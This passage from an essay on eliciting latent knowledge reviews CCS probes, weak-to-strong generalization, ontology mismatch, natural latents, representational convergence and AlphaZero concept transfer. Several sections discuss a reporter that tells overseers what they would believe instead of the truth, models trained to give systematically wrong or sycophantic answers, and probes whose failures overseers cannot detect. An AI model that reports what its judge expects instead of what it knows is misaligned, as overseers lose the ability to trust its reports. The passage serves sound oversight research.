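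$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing one of the probabilities towards zero. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would meet both conditions.

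"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the paper scored it both ways and kept the better result. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations apparently still contained the right answers when the answers it gave got worse.

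Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss has no special connection with truth. Take any function $h$ that gives each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then

$$L = \big[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

so a probe for even letter counts would do as well as a perfect probe for truth. The proof does not show that a simple probe could compute every such $h$, or that training would find it. If CCS finds truth in practice, though, the reason must be that truth stands out in the activations, since the loss alone doesn't single it out.

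To see what else CCS might detect, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance at telling good reviews from bad, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review, also chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes learned to reproduce her wrong answers, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

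These probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. For example, when the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have detected only whether it matched the answer at the end. But a coherent false belief would pass any consistency test, and a model trained on the internet would benefit from representing many people's beliefs. Burns had suggested that there might be few enough of these truth-like features to list them all and identify the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. The list would also include the vault owner's coherent but false belief about a diamond that isn't there.

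### Easy questions and hard ones

A probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but they had labels for every example. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when labels exist only for easy questions. They fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

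In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The labels fit two readings, because in Alice's prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe that had learned to detect what the model will say would therefore go wrong on Bob. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

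$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. When only the name changed from Alice to Bob and the questions did not get harder, it recovered 89% of the gap.

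The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. CCS rarely made this mistake, but it was less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. CCS can also train on unlabelled hard questions, which is supposed to be an advantage, but doing so lowered the figure to 15%. Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to detect anomalies, which doesn't require the probes to give the right answer.

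This is encouraging for the vault's owner, though her problem is harder. Bob's answers were often wrong on Alice's easy questions too, so the labels ruled out a probe that reported Bob's opinion. The owner has no examples that would rule out a probe reporting her own opinion, because it matches every label she writes. Mallen and colleagues also added Bob's mistakes to models that already had the relevant knowledge, mostly by changing the models as little as possible. A model that developed its knowledge and its misleading answers together might not keep the two as separate.

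### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels. If the small model scored 60% and the large model scored 90% when trained on correct labels, a large model that scored 75% when trained on the small model's labels would have recovered half of the gap.

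When GPT-4 was trained on standard language tasks using labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Rewarding GPT-4 for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task that matters most for training assistants, and no method worked consistently across all tasks.

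"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why future models might be harder to supervise than GPT-4, and both apply to the vault. First, GPT-4 probably had little reason to represent the typical mistakes of a small language model, so it could not easily imitate them. A very capable model will probably have a good representation of how people judge things, which makes imitating the judge easier. Second, GPT-4 had read a great deal of text in which people performed well on the tasks it was tested on. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

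A student can also outperform its teacher without having any relevant knowledge to elicit. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies simple mathematical models with random features, so the student starts with no knowledge of the task. It can still learn at a faster rate than its teacher if the teacher's errors come mostly from chance variation in its training data, because the student can smooth them out, though it can't improve on the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations for why students outperform their teachers (greater capacity, stronger regularisation, and stopping before they have learned the teacher's errors) and analyses a setting that has none of them. So a recovered gap is weaker evidence of latent knowledge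 than it appears. But people's mistakes about a doctored video are systematic, so there is no noise for a student to smooth out.

### What recent work adds

The best evidence that a model can outdo its judges on a task where people are poor comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had a model label a whole dataset by itself, searching for the labels that maximise

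$$U = \alpha P - I$$

$P$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The model was then trained on the labels found this way. One task was to pick which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Five annotators averaged about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs, while the method reached 80%, the same score as training on the correct labels gave.

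The method depends on the model already associating the question with the right concept. Wen and colleagues constructed a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, but told the model only to choose the better poem. The model did no better than chance, which was reasonable, since nobody could have guessed the rule. But this means that the method finds the concept the model associates with the question, and the overseer won't get the answers she wanted if she has a different concept in mind.

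Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such mismatches in unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy questions. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about sums. No method was reliable across the tests, though Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training.

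A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger did surprisingly well at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. An overseer without correct labels for the commands could not have told whether her probe was the more or less accurate one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

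In another approach, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the judge in each training prompt, then describe a better judge when they use the model. They trained a small model to check one-digit sums and rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, giving larger rewards when the judge was described as more suggestible. They then asked it to answer for a judge who was not suggestible at all, a kind it had never seen in training. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the descriptions. Three of the nine runs failed to improve.

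The vault's owner could try this against the human simulator by recording how many cameras the judge had on each training night, then asking the reporter to answer for a judge who sees everything. But a human simulator could match the labels by simulating a person with more cameras, and it isn't clear how it would answer for a person who sees everything. The experiment also used sums anyone can check, so it shows that a model can set aside a judge's bias, which is easier than supplying knowledge the judge lacks.

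### A question nobody asked

A probe can be accurate on questions its labeller can't answer, because the labels only need to specify what the probe should detect. If truth is the distinction in the activations that best fits the easy examples, the probe will find it, and its accuracy on hard cases will then depend on what the model has learned rather than on what the labeller knows. Mallen and colleagues' probes worked this way on Bob's hardest questions.

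But someone still has to choose the question, as with any probe. Suppose the vault's predictor also represents water seeping under the foundations that will collapse the floor within a year. If the owner asks only whether the diamond is in the room, a perfect direct translator answers "yes", and the owner learns nothing about the water.

A reporter that takes questions in ordinary language can do better, because she can ask about the floor as soon as she thinks of it. She could also ask whether there is anything else she should know. To train the reporter on that question, she would have to label what was worth knowing on each night, and she could include only dangers she had already recognised. A reporter might generalise from those to the water, but none of these experiments tests anything like this.

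Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited the problem to straightforward questions about things the owner understands. They argue that answers to such questions may be enough to use AI safely, and they leave aside questions whose terms have no counterpart in the model. So a complete solution would tell the owner facts she didn't know, but it would not be designed to teach her new concepts.

Later experiments on hidden knowledge also begin with a question. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model like those in the secret-word test, then recovered its word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. They needed no labelled examples of the secret, but they knew that it existed and that it was a word.

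Unsupervised methods come closest to finding a distinction that the overseer didn't specify. When Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS on the altered film reviews, it separated the reviews with "banana" added from those with "shed" added. But an overseer who didn't know about the added words would have seen only a probe that sorted reviews into "positive" and "negative", and she would have needed correct labels to learn that it was wrong half the time.

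## Translating between a model's concepts and human ones

Suppose the vault's owner has managed to train a direct translator, an honest reporter that looks up what the predictor represents and puts it into her words. This is straightforward if the predictor has a representation of the diamond. But the predictor might instead track millions of small parts that join and separate, with nothing that corresponds to "object". Then even "How many things are in this bag?" has no ready answer, though the reporter still has to give one. Researchers use the term *ontology mismatch* for cases like this, where the model and the person divide the world into different concepts.

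### An honest answer to an ill-fitting question

Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade and the year is 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The predictor distinguishes them and forecasts that a plan will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. She asks whether the jade will still be in the vault. "Yes" is true in her language, but it omits a change that she might care about a great deal if she understood it. If the reporter used a narrower meaning of "jade" without telling her and answered "no", she would think a thief had taken it.

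The reporter's best short answer is probably "yes, but this leaves out a difference you have no word for". To decide when to add the warning, the reporter could check whether its answer would stay the same however the owner might refine her concepts. "Is the jade there?" fails this check because the answer changes if "jade" comes to mean only jadeite, while "Is the door shut?" presumably passes. The drawback is that a very capable predictor might trigger the warning on almost every question, so the owner would learn mainly how much she was missing.

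### Two world-models and one video

In Christiano's formal version of the problem, the owner has a world-model $W = (S, P, \Omega, O)$. $S$ is the set of histories she can conceive of, such as "a thief comes and takes the diamond", and $P$ assigns each history a probability. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, which here are videos, and $O$ maps each history to the video it would produce. The predictor has its own world-model, $W' = (S', P', \Omega, O')$. Both world-models use the same $\Omega$ because they deal with the same videos, but the predictor's histories might be about particles.

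The owner's questions have a meaning only in terms of $S$. A direct translator therefore needs a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$, which might gather particles into objects. Given a question $q$ and a video $\omega$, it answers

$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

In words, it takes what probably happened in the predictor's terms, converts that into the owner's terms, and answers from there. A reporter could avoid $c$ altogether by answering

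$$\text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

which is what the owner herself would conclude from the video. This amounts to translating each of the predictor's histories by way of the video it produces:

$$c^*(s') = P(s \mid O(s) = O'(s'))$$

If two histories produce the same video, $c^*$ must translate them identically, so it discards everything the predictor represents beyond the video. It is therefore another human simulator, and it translates a safe diamond and a perfectly faked one into the same history.

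One idea for ruling out $c^*$ is to require that similar histories have similar translations. A perfect fake is very similar to a fake in which the photograph hangs slightly crooked. But $c^*$ translates the perfect fake as "the diamond is there" and the crooked one as "someone has tampered with the camera", whereas $c$ would translate both as tampering. It is difficult to say which of the predictor's internal states are similar without comparing their videos, and comparing videos would bring $c^*$ back.

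Even the correct $c$ loses information. If the predictor represents particular bacteria and the owner's world-model contains only "sick", $c$ has to leave out the bacteria. Christiano tentatively concluded that this loss is tolerable, because events that people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people do understand. For example, if tiny machines were biasing people's decisions, a reporter could warn that apparently random choices were all leaning one way. The warning could keep the owner safe, provided the predictor represents the bias and someone asks about it, but she would not learn what the machines were.

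### Counting the mappings that fit

The owner's labels do little to determine which mapping is correct, as a small example shows. Suppose the predictor describes each night by three yes-or-no facts: whether the diamond is on its pedestal ($D$), whether a thief came in ($T$), and whether someone is feeding the camera a fake picture of the diamond ($F$). That gives eight possible states. A mapping translates each state as "present" or "gone", so there are $2^8 = 256$ mappings.

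The owner can correctly label the four states in which the picture is genuine. This leaves the other four free, so $2^4 = 16$ mappings match all her labels. Four of them ignore the thief:

| Mapping says "present" when | Fake picture, diamond there | Fake picture, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Present | Gone |
| $D$ or $F$ | Present | Present |
| $D$ and not $F$ | Gone | Gone |
| Exactly one of $D$ and $F$ | Gone | Present |

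The top row is the translation the owner wants, and "$D$ or $F$" is translation by way of the video. A preference for simplicity would solve her problem if the predictor used these variables, because $D$ is the simplest mapping in them. But the predictor is built to forecast the video, so it very likely computes whether the picture will show a diamond, which is "$D$ or $F$". If it stores the diamond itself only as particle positions, "$D$ or $F$" is the simpler mapping, and the owner doesn't know which concepts the predictor uses.

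If the predictor has $n$ states, the owner has $m$ possible translations for each, and she labels $k$ of the states, then $m^{\,n-k}$ mappings fit her labels. With 20 yes-or-no facts, and so $2^{20}$ states, two possible translations for each state, and 10,000 labelled states, $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ mappings fit.

Philosophers of mind call a similar puzzle the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both with real diamonds and with good fakes, we can't tell from its correlations whether it means "diamond" or "diamond or good fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the covariance measures researchers use to compare networks can't resolve the problem either.

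### The argument from model theory

Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how sentences come out true or false under an interpretation, which consists of a collection of things and a choice of what each word refers to. Take an interpretation of the predictor's internal states under which all the owner's answers are true. Now shuffle the things with a permutation $\pi$, and change what every word refers to in the same way. For a relation $R$ such as "is inside",

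$$(a, b) \in R \iff (\pi(a), \pi(b)) \in \pi(R)$$

so every sentence keeps its truth value. "Diamond" might now refer to the predictor's representation of eggs, with "is inside" adjusted to match. Ten things can be shuffled in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways.

A reporter could even start by working out what the teacher would say, then choose meanings for the predictor's numbers that make those answers true. Each answer would be an honest translation under those meanings. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interpretation will fit inside a finite network, but a large network has many states to assign meanings to.

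This is a good argument that agreement with the teacher can't settle what the words mean, however many answers she gives. It is much weaker as a prediction of what training will produce. Few things in the world have exactly the same structure, so a fixed scrambled dictionary would probably fail on new questions, and making a new dictionary for every question is a lot of work.

The owner can also use evidence other than the answers. If a pattern represents the diamond, erasing it should make the predictor forecast an empty pedestal, while erasing the pattern for eggs should not. She could also trace each concept from the point in training where it first appears.

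### How far would a correct translation reach?

If someone did automate the search for the right mapping, a method that generalised only slightly beyond human labels could be repeated until it found every true "yes" case. A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and *helpful* if it answers "yes" on at least one case that people couldn't label. Suppose the method always produces a reporter that is both. The reporter's "yes" answers are always right, so they can serve as labels for training another reporter, which must then find at least one more case. If $N$ true "yes" cases are left to find, the process finds them all in at most $N$ rounds, provided that people can keep training predictors that contain the necessary information.

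A narrow set of labels seems unlikely to convey how human concepts apply to unusual cases. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth. The answer to "Is the dog healthy?" should not be "yes". A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a perfectly good diamond. The difference comes from what people want from dogs and diamonds, which labels for ordinary cases don't obviously capture.

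The argument relies on every case having a definite answer, and it is not an impossibility proof. If the reporter can say "unclear" about the mirror-image dog, the process can stop there and still judge every faked diamond correctly. One reply is that recognising an unclear case itself takes knowledge of human purposes, since rotating a dog is harmless but reflecting it is fatal. But the owner doesn't need a ruling on every strange case, because she can pick plans whose outcomes are clear.

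### Concepts that the world makes natural

Optimists point to how well translation works in practice. Young children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they can already distinguish most of the things it might mean. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, attributes this to the structure of the world. It holds that low-dimensional summaries capture most of what matters for prediction, and that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

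Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, say recordings of one engine on Monday and Thursday. Each explains the recordings with a hidden variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. The theorem assumes two things:

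- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- **Mediation:** each hidden variable accounts for everything the recordings have in common, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.

Alice can then be sure that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*. This means that she could work it out from either recording alone:

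$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The proof is short. All the information the recordings share must pass through $\Lambda^B$. If Alice can read her variable from either recording, that variable is shared information, so $\Lambda^B$ must determine it. Conversely, Bob may use either the Monday or the Thursday recording itself as his hidden variable, so $\Lambda^B$ is guaranteed to determine Alice's variable only if each recording does.

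Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate it, and once it is known, distant portions provide almost no further information about each other.

In the garage example, the theorem is encouraging about translating from the network's variables to the concept "worn belt". A good mechanic could detect a worn belt in either recording, which is enough for the first half of the proof, even though the belt doesn't account for everything the two recordings share (they also share the make of engine). If the network's variables do account for everything the recordings share, they determine whether the belt is worn, so a correct translation exists.

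The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network's concepts can be translated into the manager's. The faint unevenness between cylinders is also present in both recordings, but the manager's concepts leave it out, so they fail the mediation condition. The agreement condition fails too, because the network can predict Thursday's recording from Monday's better than she can. The theorem guarantees translation where two predictors do equally well, but the network's unfamiliar concepts are likely to be the ones that let it predict better.

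The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures error as average uncertainty, in bits. If the diamond is missing on one in every thousand nights when the video shows it, the video leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The error is small by this measure, but it occurs only on the nights the owner is worried about, when the diamond is missing and the video still shows it.

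Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and that where they do, people still have to discover which words match which variables. The forum post *an ontology of representations limits of universality* accepts the mathematics but expresses doubt that the concepts people care about will generally satisfy the conditions. Even "mass" is a difficult case, because Newton's and Einstein's versions agree numerically over a wide range but follow different rules. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that such terms change meaning from one theory to the next.

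### Are networks converging on shared concepts?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest that few representations work well for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find them, and that a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further.

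To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images paired with captions. For each pair, they listed the $k$ pairs with the nearest images in one model and the $k$ pairs with the nearest captions in the other. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. If the lists for pair $i$ have $m_i$ entries in common, the score for $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{kn}$$

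Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that bigger networks can score higher by chance, partly because they have more layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the image-caption pairs and counting only similarity above the shuffled level. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85, so they concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other.

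Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement is coarse. The earlier tests used 1,024 image-caption pairs, so an item's nearest neighbours were often only vaguely like it. When they searched among 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same model of car. The overlap held steady only when the neighbourhoods grew with the collection, which suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories.

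The most recent test, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, so convergence is not limited to small neighbourhoods. The convergence weakened as the test required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

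These results suggest that a concept like "car" will usually have a counterpart in another model, though the finer distinctions within it may not. They don't show why the models are similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from shared architecture. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics of the hypothesis identifies only a statistic of which observations occur together in the data. People collected those data with their own instruments, mostly at a human scale, so networks could converge on the world as people have recorded it.

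### Concepts that only a stronger system has

Even perfect convergence among today's models would be little evidence of whether people could understand a much stronger one. Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement between two models is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. If the same limits apply to people, a person interpreting a stronger model is in the position of the weaker model, limited by their own capacity.

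*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. If strong systems converge on concepts that people lack, the systems will have those concepts in common, but M − H will be just as large. A translation worked out for one system might still carry over to the others.

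Agreement between models can also come from shared ignorance. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very different from their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. *Convergence Without Understanding* likewise finds that language models are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of a real concept would be most misled on unfamiliar inputs.

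Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They allow that a specialised system might use effective shortcuts that no other system shares. The garage's network and AlphaZero are both specialised systems.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that can't be translated into ours at all. A creature with such concepts would need something like a language whose sentences were largely true but impossible for us to translate. But we understand truth in a foreign language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German. If we could translate none of the creature's noises, we would have no grounds for calling them true, or even a language.

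Davidson thought that we can make sense of partial failures of translation only when most of the translation succeeds. To work out what any of a speaker's words mean, we have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true by our own standards. When the speaker then says something odd, we can attribute it to a strange belief about a familiar thing or to an unfamiliar concept, and the evidence may not show which is right.

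Davidson's argument gives some reassurance that translation won't fail completely, but interpretability rarely faces complete failure. The garage's network at least has an output the manager understands, the chance of a breakdown, and she can check whether it is accurate. Davidson's argument still allows that she could translate the network's concepts of the belt, the pistons and the oil but have no word for the unevenness between cylinders.

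Differences between a model's concepts and human ones can make it hard to tell when the model is wrong. When Evo 2's prophage feature fired on scrambled sequences, for example, biologists could have called this either a mistake about viruses or a correct use of another concept.

Thomas Nagel objected to this kind of argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that there was nothing to understand.

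## How chess concepts were taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Nagel's example concerns people who could never learn what they were missing. Researchers can test whether real people can learn a stronger system's concepts, and the most direct attempt so far was in chess. Players have written down what they know about chess for centuries, and computers have been stronger than the best players since about the end of the 1990s.

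AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. A *tree search* then runs the network many times as it explores sequences of moves and replies, gradually concentrating on the most promising ones.

### Concepts that players had already named

The earlier of two studies of AlphaZero's internals, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined only the network and looked mainly for concepts that people had defined in advance. The researchers, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes on every layer of versions of the network saved over a million training steps. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Within a trained network, their accuracy typically rose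 over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

After about 100,000 training steps, probes on AlphaZero's later layers became worse at predicting how Stockfish, the conventional engine, values each side's pieces. Probes also predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first and then worse as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have replaced these human formulas with better ones, but a probe's falling score can't show whether it did, or what the new formulas are.

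The probes' mistakes were sometimes more informative than their successes. The researchers looked at the positions where a probe was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. This was probably because AlphaZero's network had already accounted for the capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood. The researchers could recognise this pattern because they knew what capturing a queen means. They also looked for structure in the activations without starting from named concepts, and found several factors that people could interpret. They ended by asking whether similar work could teach people something new.

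### From a preferred plan to a vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the final version of their 2023 preprint. They had no labels for concepts nobody had named, so they used the choices AlphaZero makes in its search, which produces one chosen line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept accounts for the choice, it should be more strongly present in the positions along the chosen line than in those along a rejected one.

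Let $z_t^+$ be the activation at one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The method finds a *concept vector* $v$, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept, by solving

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. For a plan that works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros meets every condition as written and makes the sum zero, but it represents no concept, so a working version has to require the inequality to hold by some margin.

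A single comparison leaves too many possible vectors, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that split off from the chosen line later on. If $j$ is the point where a rejected line splits off, the conditions become

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq T - 5$$

Even this is a weak constraint. A line ten moves long gives at most $10 \times 5 = 50$ inequalities, while $v$ has 16,384 numbers at one of the layers Schut and colleagues used. With so many numbers to adjust, some vector will nearly always fit, even if AlphaZero preferred the line for reasons that apply to no other position. The existence of a vector is therefore almost no evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors stood for familiar ideas or worked in only one position, and they relied on filters to remove these.

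They also took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, keeping those where two late versions of it chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, so the stronger would score about 61% of the points in a match between them. An idea that separates two players this strong is unlikely to be basic.

Once Schut and colleagues had a vector, they looked for other positions, which they call *prototypes*, where the same inequalities hold. Each prototype makes a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move. In one, Black's king is exposed and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the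 only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

### Teaching a weaker network

To find out whether a vector stood for something that could be passed on, Schut and colleagues tried to teach it to another network. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero, which already understood chess. They measured how much it knew about a concept by how often its preferred move agreed with the teacher's on $n$ of the concept's prototypes:

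$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of prototypes where both prefer the same move}}{n}$$

For each concept, the researchers used the latest version of AlphaZero whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. They trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on unseen prototypes as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's moves as answers, and it improved much less.

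Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on *random* positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes evidently taught some general chess skill along with the concept, or perhaps they were better lessons. A player in the human study who improved on a concept's puzzles after studying its prototypes could have benefited in the same general way.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the rule that the student must start below 0.2. Many of the vectors may therefore have failed because even early versions of AlphaZero found the right moves, not because the concepts could not be taught.

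### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

Grandmasters might already know the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted a measure of novelty that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, so they compared positions from human games with positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and computed the *rank* of the activations at several layers, separately for each source. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all the activations.

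| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games need about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23, so Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in those two layers. At the input, AlphaZero's games need slightly fewer directions than human games. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra directions in the later layers don't come merely from a greater variety of boards.

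They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. Let $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ be directions taken from the human games and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ directions taken from AlphaZero's games. The score compares how well each set can rebuild $v$:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

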